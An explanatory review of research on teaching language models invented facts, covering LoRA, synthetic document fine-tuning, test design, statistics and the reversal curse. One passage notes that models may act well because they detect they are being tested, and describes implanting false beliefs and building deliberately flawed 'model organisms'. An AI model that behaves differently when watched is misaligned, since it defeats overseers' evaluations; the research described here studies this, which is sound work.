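# Teaching language models fictional facts: how far the facts spread and what statistical tests can show

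## Why teach a language model facts that are not true?

In experiments with fictional facts, researchers invent a claim, train a language model on text that presents it as true, and then question the model to see which of its answers reflect the claim. Some questions reword the training text, some translate it, and some set a task where the claim is relevant but not mentioned. Because the researchers made the claim up, they know what they taught the model and in what form, which nobody knows about the facts a model has learned from the web.

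One such claim is that Zorvathine, a fictional metal, melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a model on claims of this sort and then asked it, among other things, how to make solid Zorvathine liquid. A model that answers "cool it" has learned something more useful than one that can only recite the claim, and it takes an experiment to tell which of the two a training recipe produces.

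### Weights, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is. It turns the text into numbers and multiplies them, layer after layer, by large tables of numbers called matrices. The numbers in these matrices are the model's weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, states that leading models have more than a trillion of them. When a model completes "Dante was born in" with "Florence", the answer comes from this multiplication, and nobody can look it up in the weights as they could in an encyclopedia.

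Training sets the model's weights. The model predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually follows. Pre-training repeats this over trillions of words, mostly from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. Experimenters usually teach fictional facts this way, though some mix them into the pre-training text instead.

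In full fine-tuning every weight can move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. If W is a matrix with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces it with

W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number such as 16. Only A and B change during training. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, that means about 131,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and afterwards one can add BA into W and get an ordinary model of the original size. On GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

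The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning probably matters little for learning at the scale of most of these experiments. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets if the add-on covers all layers of the model, and falls behind once the data exceed what the add-on can hold. The evidence on forgetting conflicts. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a small language model, BERT, on a series of tasks and repeated the experiment five times. BERT lost 19.9 percentage points on the earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and only 0.6 with LoRA, but its final average accuracy was lower with LoRA, 59.5% against 64.5%. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the methods where they had learned equally well and found no advantage for LoRA. On a set of medical exam questions,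 forgetting was 50.4% with LoRA and 46.5% with full fine-tuning. So LoRA may reduce forgetting mainly when the model learns less. O'Neill and colleagues ran their comparison of training texts with both methods and got the same pattern from each.

### Why real facts make poor test material

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on an English text about a real person, asks about that person in Arabic, and gets the right answer. The fact may have transferred from English to Arabic, or the answer may have come from an Arabic page about the same person in the model's pre-training data.

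A model's earlier exposure to a fact greatly affects whether it can answer questions about it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many pre-training documents were relevant to each question in a trivia test. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to above 55% on questions with about ten thousand. Questions with few relevant documents might simply be harder, so they also trained a smaller model twice, with and without the relevant documents. Accuracy was lower without them, and it dropped most on questions that originally had many.

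Counting the relevant documents in a model's training data is possible in principle, but slow and imprecise. Kandpal and colleagues treated a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They read a sample of the matching documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. They could only estimate the counts for GPT-3 because OpenAI had not published its training data.

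Experimenters don't have to count how often an invented fact appears in the training data, because they choose that number (the dose) themselves. They also choose the language, wording and kind of document it appears in (the context). Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, one of them about a company named Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles, and mixed them into the pre-training data of models that learned two languages. They split the facts into sixteen groups and gave each group a different combination of doses, with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 appearances in each language. Each fact in one group appeared 1,000 times in English and never in Arabic, which nobody could guarantee for a real fact.

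A model may have seen an invented name before the experiment, or may be able to guess an invented fact, so careful experimenters check. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) searched a public training corpus for samples of real and invented names. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 write biographies of fictitious authors, and in the first batch most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and wrote books with "echoes" or "shadows" in the title. Another model with similar tendencies could score well on questions about such authors without training on the biographies, so Maini and colleagues specified birthplaces, birth years and title words themselves. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, had a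 strong model try every question without the invented document, and used only the questions it could not answer in their accuracy tests.

### Made-up entities and contradicted truths

Some fictional facts are about things that do not exist. For example, Carmen Montenegro, a fictitious author in TOFU, writes historical fiction. Other fictional facts contradict the truth about real things. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents in which cakes bake at 450 °F instead of the 350 °F in real recipes.

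An untrained model has no information about Carmen Montenegro, so it can only guess her genre, and nothing it learned earlier competes with the new fact. But it already has an answer about cakes, backed by many recipes, and the training has to override it. A contradiction also has consequences that must be worked out. Slocum and colleagues taught one model that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which raises the question of whether a year on Earth still has the same length. They therefore described a whole world around each false claim and graded the claims by plausibility. The grades range from events after the model's training data end, which no earlier text contradicts, to "egregious" falsehoods like the one about gravity. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses the same grades.

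Zorvathine is a borderline case because the metal is made up but its behaviour contradicts what holds for metals in general. If a trained model recommends heating the solid, it may have failed to learn the fact, or it may have learned the fact and still followed the general rule. The second explanation hardly applies to wrong answers about Carmen Montenegro.

### The experiment in four parts

The base model is the model before training on the fictional fact, whether or not it was already an assistant. (Some researchers use the term only for a model that has had pre-training and no post-training.) The training context is the form, language, prompt or type of document in which the fact appears during training. A transfer context is a context absent from training in which researchers test the fact. The gain over base is the trained model's score minus the base model's score on the same questions.

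O'Neill and colleagues mostly used Qwen3-4B, a freely available model with 4 billion weights, as the base model. They used two training contexts, one that repeated a single statement of the fact in two fixed formats and one with 24 varied examples. The transfer contexts were new questions, which they wrote separately. The base model got 4% of these questions right under lenient grading, and 91% when it could read the fact in its prompt. A trained model that scored 50% would therefore have a gain over base of 46 points out of a possible 87 or so. Bad questions could not explain why it fell short of 91%, since the base model reached that score with the fact in its prompt.

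Subtracting the base score matters more when the measure is crude. Maini and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer's wording they reproduced. One of their models, Llama-2-7B, scored 0.36 before it had seen any of the biographies, presumably because a reply that repeats the author's name and the terms of the question already shares words with the correct answer. After training it scored 0.98. The gain over base of 0.62 is for the training context, since the model had trained on these questions. It does not show how the model would do on other kinds of questions.

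### Who needs the answer

People who keep models up to date have the most direct interest in this research. A model's pre-training data end at some date, and a company may want to add later events or its own internal documents. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after its pre-training data ended. After forty passes over the articles, the model answered 11% of exam-style questions about them correctly. With that many passes, too little exposure is an unlikely explanation. To find out why the model had trouble using the articles to answer questions, Zhao and colleagues ran about 4,000 further experiments, varying the format of the training text, the type of question and whether the subject was real or fictional.

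Fictional facts also help researchers study how to remove knowledge from a model. A private person who appears in one Wikipedia article may have a legal right to be removed from a model, and "unlearning" methods try to do this without retraining it from the beginning. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had never seen the data. Testing this requires a comparison model trained without that data, which would take a new pre-training run for a real person but only a second fine-tuning run for a fictitious author. Maini and colleagues invented 200 fictitious authors for this reason. None of the four unlearning methods they tried worked well. Later work still uses these fictitious authors, for example *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026). Forgetting must also transfer across wordings, because a model that still states a fact when asked differently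 has not forgotten it.

Safety researchers teach models false claims to see how the models then behave. A model may act well because it has noticed signs that it is being tested. Sutradhar and Roger describe one remedy, which is to make the model believe that no test is taking place. By "believe" they mean only that the model behaves as if the claim were true. Researchers also build "model organisms", models with a deliberately installed flaw, as biologists breed mice with a particular disease. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) as the standard tool for such work. SDF trains a model on many machine-written documents that all presuppose the claim. These methods depend on the claim transferring to the model's actions. If the model repeats the claim when asked about it but ignores it when acting,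 its behaviour in the test shows little about what a model with that belief would do.

### The statistical vocabulary

The order of the training examples and the starting values of LoRA's matrix A are random. A *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices, and each new seed gives an independent repetition of the training. If five seeds gave gains over base of 2, 9, 4, 7 and 8 percentage points, the mean gain would be 6 points.

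The *standard deviation* measures how far single runs typically lie from their mean. Here the distances from the mean of 6 are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 34. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of runs) and taking the square root gives 2.9 points. The *standard error* measures how far the mean would typically be from the true average gain if someone repeated the five-run experiment. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 2.9/√5, or 1.3 points. Adding runs shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly the same.

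A *null hypothesis* is the statement that researchers use a test to try to reject. Usually it is that the true average gain is zero, but in an equivalence test it is that the effect is at least as large as some stated margin. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. In the example, the mean lies 4.6 standard errors from zero, which for five runs gives a p-value of about 0.01 under the usual test, the t-test. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. In the five BERT runs, the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning gave p = 0.002. If the two methods caused equal forgetting, a difference at least this consistent would occur in about two of every thousand experiments.

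A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of many repetitions of the experiment. With five runs, the interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side of the mean, which gives 2.4 to 9.6 points in the example.

*Power* is the probability that an experiment rejects the null hypothesis when a real effect of a given size exists. It depends on the size of the effect, the scatter between runs and the number of runs. With five runs and a standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs, an experiment would reach p < 0.05 about 92% of the time if the true gain were 6 points, and about 42% of the time if it were 3 points.

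## How is an experiment on the spread of a fact built?

To measure how far a fact spreads, experimenters have to choose the facts, the training text, the contexts to test, a way of scoring answers, and the models to compare. A weak choice in any of these can produce a gain over the base model when the fact hasn't spread, or hide a gain when it has.

### Inventing the facts

Experimenters often need hundreds of invented facts, so they usually have a language model write them. Language models tend to repeat themselves, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave GPT-4o a year and a few random words for each of 100 invented events. They also told it to avoid science-fiction themes such as time travel. GPT-4o expanded each event into a sheet of people, places, dates and causes, then used the sheet to write 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia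 entries and two blog posts. It also wrote five questions about each document, or 7,500 in all.

GPT-4o then tried to answer every question twice, once blind (with only the question) and once with the document in its prompt. If it gets a question wrong even with the document, the question is probably vague or the expected answer is wrong. Kirchenbauer and colleagues dropped exact duplicates and the questions that GPT-4o could answer blind, which left 3,036. They looked for duplicates only among the questions, so two different questions about one event can still share the answer "Lake Ypsilon". Such a pair gives less evidence than two questions about unrelated facts.

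When the invented fact contradicts a truth, it is useful to check the probability the base model assigns to the false answer. Slocum and colleagues measured this by offering the base model a true and a false option. On most of their tests, the probability of the false option accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well the training worked across their 24 false facts. Asking the base model to rate the claims for plausibility from 1 to 10 was less informative.

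The base model sometimes already prefers the false option. Slocum and colleagues created some of their facts by changing the outcomes of real events that happened after the model's training data ended. In one, the Assad regime crushes the uprising of December 2024. Newsworthy events tend to be surprising, so the invented version was often more plausible to a model that had seen neither.

Scoring is easier if each false fact has a competing description to compare it with. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) paired a description of each false claim with a description of the truth. A speculative claim about the future has no true version, so *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* uses a second invented scenario for 2027, in which a "Machine Cognition Consortium" concludes that language models are not moral persons.

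### Choosing the training text

The simplest training text states the fact in the same words every time. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people with six attributes each: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Each biography has one sentence per attribute, and a program picks each sentence from about 50 templates. In the basic version, every person has a single biography, which the model sees repeatedly. Other versions give each person several biographies in different wordings, shuffle the six sentences, or replace "she" with the full name. Each kind of variation can be switched on separately, so comparing the versions shows which kind helps.

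Training on question-answer pairs teaches the model the form of the test as well as the fact. If the test repeats those questions, the model can recite the answers it saw in training. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on questions about half of the people in their data and tested it on questions about the other half, for whom it had seen only biographies. The model can learn from the first half what a question looks like and what sort of answer it needs, so unfamiliarity with questions does not explain a failure on the second half.

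Whole documents are most like the text from which models learn real facts. Experimenters who use them also have to decide how much ordinary text to mix in. Kirchenbauer and colleagues settled on 5% invented documents and 95% web text. When they tried 50% and 100% invented documents, the models seemed to memorise the documents word for word without ever getting better at related text.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning in full

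Wang and colleagues described the SDF pipeline in April 2025, building on earlier safety experiments. Slocum and colleagues refined it, and their version works as follows.

1. The experimenters start from a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. One of them describes a Dr. Elena Marconi, who discovers in 2018 that traders unconsciously place orders at price levels related to the Fibonacci sequence. It adds an analysis of 14 million trades, brain scans of traders, and a hedge fund that improved its forecasts.
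2. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It turns each type into specific ideas and writes documents from the ideas. In Wang and colleagues' version, it first breaks the universe context into key facts and does all this for each of them.
3. The model criticises and revises every document.
4. The experimenters put the same short tag in front of every document. They "mask" the tag, which means that the model reads it but does not train to predict it.
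5. They mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages from a public collection called C4.
6. They fine-tune an assistant model on the mixture with LoRA, predicting the next word as in pre-training.

The documents average about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), so one fact takes about 20 million tokens of invented text. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

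In Wang and colleagues' corrected results, revising the documents modestly strengthened the model's belief in the claim. They had originally reported a large benefit, but in June 2025 they added a note about a bug. The model that wrote the first drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts were inconsistent with it, and revision was correcting those inconsistencies. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that one round of revision helped and a second did not. In their tests, stating the claim clearly and agreeing with the universe context mattered most. Realism mattered much less, and whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference.

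The tag and the web pages are needed because a model trained only on documents about one subject starts to bring that subject up everywhere. For example, a model taught false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, may mention the drug when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy. This would distort a test of transfer, because a model that mentions 450 °F at every opportunity will score well on baking tasks without having connected the fact to the task. The model can learn to write about the subject after the tag, and the web pages give it practice at writing about other things. Together they reduced the unwanted mentions considerably, though the trained models still brought up the subject somewhat more often than the base model.

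The synthetic documents also have a recognisable style. Slocum and colleagues found that words expressing surprise were much more common in them than in web text. When the researchers asked the trained models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often revealed the implanted fact.

An experiment can use fewer than 40,000 documents. The trained models typically began to answer in line with the false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 models on one fact each, using 10,000 documents per model. If someone trains a model on 500 documents and finds no transfer, an obvious possible explanation is that 500 was too few.

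The pipeline also works with invented chats, which is useful when a company lets customers fine-tune its model only on chats. Slocum and colleagues taught facts to GPT-4.1 this way. In tests on other models, chats worked as well as documents, provided that the model trained on both the user's messages and the assistant's replies.

### Ordering the transfer contexts

It helps to arrange the transfer contexts by their distance from the training text, because the point at which the gain disappears then shows how far the fact has spread. For the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, taught through English documents, the order might be:

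- **Paraphrase.** The model completes a reworded version of a sentence from the documents.
- **New request form.** It answers a direct question, or fills in the temperature in a table of oven settings.
- **New language.** It answers the question in Korean. Slocum and colleagues translated their questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.
- **Application.** It answers a question about a consequence of the fact, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment.
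- **Combination with other knowledge.** It estimates a bakery's maintenance budget, for which it has to combine the baking temperature with what it knows about wear on ovens.
- **Practical task.** It writes the software for a smart oven. Nobody asks about the temperature, but the program needs one.

Some evidence suggests that distance matters in this way. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that when models were trained on liberal or conservative conversations, their answers shifted less on questions further from the training topics. The training still affected a practical task that tested for gender bias. However, these models were taught opinions, and facts may spread differently.

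The order is also only a rough guess, because the contexts differ in several ways at once. A Korean translation changes every word but not the meaning, whereas a budget estimate adds several steps of reasoning in the same language. Oven software looks nothing like the training documents, but writing it may be easier than estimating the budget, since it only requires putting one number in the right place. An experimenter who wants to know why transfer fails should change one thing at a time, for example by asking the budget question in English and in Korean.

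A transfer context must also be absent from training. Among 40,000 documents of many types, some may well be safety manuals for bakeries, and then the question about safety rules tests recall rather than transfer. Experimenters can search their own documents for such overlaps, but with real facts it is harder to be sure that the training text contains none. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned English and continued its training on Persian text from which they had removed certain facts. Removing the sentences in which the relevant terms appeared together did not eliminate all traces of a fact.

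### Scoring the answers

Allen-Zhu and Li counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. This takes little work and leaves no room for judgement, but it rejects right answers that are worded differently, such as "MIT" when the expected answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". The score also has to be compared with what guessing would achieve. Many of the invented people's employers are based in New York, so a model that always gives New York as the place of work is right fairly often.

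A multiple-choice test only requires the model to pick the answer, which it may do even when it would not produce the answer unprompted. The weak point is the wrong options. Kirchenbauer and colleagues took theirs from the answers to other questions, using a small model to find options of the right grammatical form. Some are too easy to rule out. For the question of who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, the options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". "Western and Eastern" appears in almost a third of all the questions. Other wrong options are too close to the right answer, such as "shared suffering and humanity" where the right answer is "shared suffering". A model that has not learned the facts can therefore score above the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that has learned them can score below 100%.

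Wrong answers that are too easy to rule out also inflate measures of transfer across languages. Oji and colleagues compared randomly chosen wrong answers with harder ones, and far more knowledge appeared to have moved from English to Persian when they used the random ones.

**Probability of the answer.** Experimenters can also compute how probable the model finds the expected answer after the question. They multiply the probabilities of its tokens and usually report the negative logarithm, called the loss:

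loss = −log P(answer | question) = −Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens of the answer).

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, its probability is 0.04 and the loss is 3.2. If training raises the middle probability to 0.4, the loss falls to 1.8, but the model will usually still write the wrong answer if some other token has probability 0.5 at that position. The loss can therefore show learning that the other scores miss. But it can also fall without the model learning the fact, because training on a thousand documents full of invented names may make every invented name more probable, including the right one.

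Open-ended answers, such as a budget estimate or a program, must be read to be scored, and a **judge model** can do this. Slocum and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the true and false descriptions, the question and the answer, and asked which description the answer fitted better. They left out answers that the judge rated ambiguous.

Leaving out the questions a model declines to answer can distort the measured gain over the base model. On questions about events after the end of the training data, the base model declined about half of the time and the trained model about a fifth of the time, and Slocum and colleagues calculated the scores from the remaining answers. Suppose the base model answers 50 of 100 questions, and 30 of those answers fit the false claim. The trained model answers 80, and 64 of those fit. The score then rises from 60% to 80% of the answers given, a gain of 20 points,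 but from 30% to 64% of all questions, a gain of 34 points. Both calculations are valid, and a study should report how many answers it left out so that readers can do both.

A judge also can't tell whether a model treats the claim as true or is only pretending to. When Slocum and colleagues told a model that hadn't been trained on a claim to pretend it was true, the model scored well on open-ended questions.

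### Choosing the comparisons

Besides the base and trained models, the experiment includes two more arms (versions of the model given the same test) to help explain any gain by the trained model over the base model.

In the placebo arm, the model gets the same training on text that does not contain the fact. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained a model on web text alone, with the same settings, and its scores on the invented questions did not improve. This rules out further training alone as the cause of the gain, but the gain could still come from the style of the invented documents, which the web text lacks. To rule out style too, the placebo text must consist of documents about other invented facts, written by the same model from the same instructions.

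Control facts, which are invented in the same way but never taught, serve a similar purpose without another training run. Experimenters test the trained model on them alongside the taught facts. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, training shifted a 3-billion-weight model's beliefs on related matters in the expected direction, but it also shifted control beliefs that should have stayed the same. In an 8-billion-weight model, the control beliefs were more stable, and the related ones did not always change much. Without the controls, the fact would have seemed to spread better in the smaller model.

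In the remaining arm, the base model is given the fact in its prompt, as in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment with Zorvathine. Its score serves as an upper bound, but that score depends on the prompt. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 prompts for each false fact and kept the most convincing one, which worked better than pasting in the universe context. If a claim contradicts the truth, a trained model may score higher than the prompted one, because the prompted model can disregard its prompt. When Slocum and colleagues told the models to reason from first principles, prompted models abandoned the false claim more readily than trained ones.

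### Reading the table

The table below shows a complete experiment with one transfer context. The numbers are invented percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Taught facts, training context | Taught facts, transfer context | Control facts, transfer context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Base model with the fact in its prompt | 97 | 91 | 90 |
| After placebo training on web text | 6 | 7 | 7 |
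| After training on the taught facts | 95 | 40 | 15 |

The score in the training context shows whether the model learned the facts. It rose from 4 to 95, so the model learned them. If it had risen only to 10, we could not conclude anything about transfer from a low score in the transfer context.

*Did it improve in the transfer context?* The gain over base is 40 − 4 = 36 points.

*How much of the gain is due to the taught facts?* The score on control facts also rose, by 15 − 5 = 10 points, though nobody taught the model those facts. Subtracting this leaves the fact-specific gain:

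(40 − 4) − (15 − 5) = 26 points.

Scores on the control facts rose by 10 points. Placebo training raised them by 2 points, so further training itself explains little of the improvement. The other 8 points probably come from something the invented documents have in common, such as their style or the kinds of names in them.

The questions on taught and control facts are about equally hard, since the base model scored 91 on the taught facts and 90 on the control facts when it had the fact in its prompt. The fact-specific gain is 26 points out of a possible 87 (91 − 4).

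The subtraction works only if the taught and control facts are alike, and the best way to ensure this is to invent them all together and then choose at random which to teach. In a second run the two sets can swap roles, so that every question is asked once about a taught fact and once about a control fact. Each additional transfer context needs two more columns.

Published experiments rarely measure everything in the table. Slocum and colleagues compared a base, a prompted and a trained model in their main comparison, but had no placebo arm. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a base model, a placebo arm and trained models, and used events held out of training as control facts, but they did not test the same models with the documents in the prompt.

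### Ready-made datasets

An experimenter can also take the facts from an existing dataset, though each suits some contexts better than others.

- The synthetic biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li are good for studying recall across wordings on a large scale, but most of the attributes are random and independent of each other, which leaves little to reason about.
- TOFU, with its 200 fictitious authors, provides questions and answers without documents, so a test of transfer from documents to questions needs extra material.
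- *Fictional Knowledge*, by Chang and colleagues (2024), leans towards futuristic subjects such as interstellar travel, Kirchenbauer and colleagues note, and tests recall with unfinished sentences in which the missing ending is a name.
- *New News*, by Park and colleagues (2025), has only 75 hypothetical news articles and 375 questions, which the researchers curated by hand to compare fine-tuning on an article with reading it in the prompt.
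- FictionalQA has 1,500 documents in five styles with matching questions, so an experimenter can hold out a style or a whole event, but most of the answers are short phrases from the text and do not test reasoning.

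## Can a model recall a taught fact when it is asked in a new way?

The smallest change of context is to ask for the same fact, in the same language, with a different question. A person who has learned that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can answer both "What did Daphne Barrington direct?" and "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" In 2023, two research groups found that language models can often answer only one of the two questions. Later experiments explained much of this failure and changed what we can conclude from a wrong answer.

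### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on single sentences about fictitious celebrities. For 30 of them, the name always came before the description, as in the sentence about Barrington. For another 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. The training text described a third group in both orders, so that the model could learn that the name and description can come in either order.

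The largest model named the composer from the description 96.7% of the time, but gave the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For the celebrities whose names came first, the scores were 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. Exact matching might have hidden some partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also compared probabilities. Given a description, the model did not assign the right name a detectably higher probability than a random name from the training data. Other training settings, another family of models and a larger dataset did not help.

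They also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since the web presumably contains many more sentences that start with the celebrity than with the parent.

Models probably fail at reversed questions because they are trained to predict the next word. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but a reversed question depends on the probability of A after B, which the sentence doesn't train. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training on forward facts alone leaves the weights that would hold the reverse facts at zero. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes a related proof for a one-layer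 model, in which the reverse answer never becomes more probable than a random guess. Berglund and colleagues had earlier measured a similar result in GPT-3.

If this is right, a remedy must make the model predict A from B at some point in training. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. Another remedy places a copy of the sentence, with some words hidden, before the full sentence, so that the model must sometimes work out the name from the description. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this on fictitious celebrities with a model of 4 billion weights. After ordinary training, the model scored near 0% on reversals, although the training text gave many other facts in both directions. Hiding words raised the score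 to 45.0%, but the score was 0% when the name was never one of the hidden words. The model's representation of a fact stayed far from that of its reverse. The model therefore seems to store the reverse as a separate entry, without learning that one sentence implies the other.

### Memorised text that questions cannot reach

Allen-Zhu and Li found that models can also fail when the question does not reverse the fact. Their models learned the text of invented biographies almost perfectly. But a model trained on one biography per person, and then on questions about half of the people, correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half. Larger models and more than a thousand passes over the biographies did not solve the problem. Much of the 9.7% came from questions about birth dates, which always directly followed the name in the biographies.

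Varying the biographies did solve the problem. With five versions per person that differed in both wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Five versions that differed only in wording gave 41%, and five shuffles of the same six sentences gave 70%. At least in this dataset, varying the order of the facts helped more than varying their wording.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's attributes from the model's internal state at several points in the biography. When the model had been trained on only one version of each biography, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to all the earlier details, such as the person's birth date, birth city and university, but a question supplies only the person's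 name. When the model had been trained on five shuffled versions, the classifier was right almost every time as soon as the model had read the person's name.

Two of their other results suggest that a model can learn the facts and learn how to retrieve them separately. When they mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. When only some people had several biographies, accuracy also rose for people who had one.

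### The same facts in the prompt

Models can make these inferences easily when the fact is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity data or put all of the data in the prompt. They then compared the probability the model gave the right name with the probabilities of three wrong ones. With the data in the prompt, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning it was almost never right, although guessing would have given 25%. The fine-tuned model gave higher probability to names that had followed a description in training, whatever description it now read. So a score near zero can come from a habit learned in training rather than from a lack of information.

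Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve fine-tuning. They gave a model the training data in its prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the training text. This brought the fine-tuned model's performance close to the prompted model's on the celebrity data. The method avoids the reversal curse rather than fixing it, because the training text now includes the reversed sentences.

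Lampinen and colleagues also found an exception to the reversal curse. They took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense words, and wrote short articles about it. A model fine-tuned on these articles did better than chance on reversals without any added inferences. They suggest that the model could use other sentences in the articles to make the connection. For example, a model that has read that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can connect eagles with birds without reversing anything. Tests that use isolated one-sentence facts may therefore overstate how hard reversal is for facts taught through many related documents, as in SDF.

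In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) describe the reversal curse as one example of a wider problem, which is that models fail to learn what the current task does not need but a later one might. Retrieving the relevant training examples at test time reduced many of these failures.

### Separating the fact from the way of asking

In most of these experiments, the model learned the fact and its wording together. When it failed on a new wording, it might have learned the fact too weakly, or learned the fact well but not how to retrieve it from that request. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated these explanations by training in two stages. They mainly used Pythia-410M, a small model with 410 million weights and no assistant training, and 2,000 invented country-capital pairs.

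The first stage trained two copies of the model on 1,000 of the pairs, with the same amount of text for each copy. One copy's text gave the pairs only as statements, "The capital of A is B." The other copy's text gave the same pairs in five forms: that statement, a question with its answer, a short dialogue, a key-value entry ("Capital of A: B.") and an instruction to name the country's capital, followed by the answer.

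In the second stage, both copies trained on the other 1,000 pairs, the target facts. These appeared only as statements, about eleven times each, among sentences from Wikipedia. The text was identical for both copies. Jang and colleagues then tested 300 target facts with eight requests, of which only the plain statement had occurred in training. They repeated the whole experiment with eight seeds, using each seed for both copies so that they could compare the copies in pairs.

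The table gives the average percentage of capitals that each copy produced correctly.

| Request | After practice with statements only | After practice with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
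| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| – Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |

One copy never succeeded on the list entry "– Capital of X:", while the other almost always did. The second stage was the same for both, so the difference must come from the first stage, before country X appeared in either copy's training data.

Jang and colleagues found no sign that the copy with more varied practice had simply learned the target facts better. Both copies were almost perfect on the plain statement. The researchers also compared the probability each copy gave the right capital and its margin over the most probable wrong one, and both confidence intervals for the difference between the copies included zero. These intervals do not prove that the copies learned equally well, but a difference too small to detect in the training form is a poor explanation for the gap between 0.0% and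 97.7%.

Training on the target facts for four times as many updates did not help either. The copy that had practised only on statements still scored 0.0% on the list entry with every seed.

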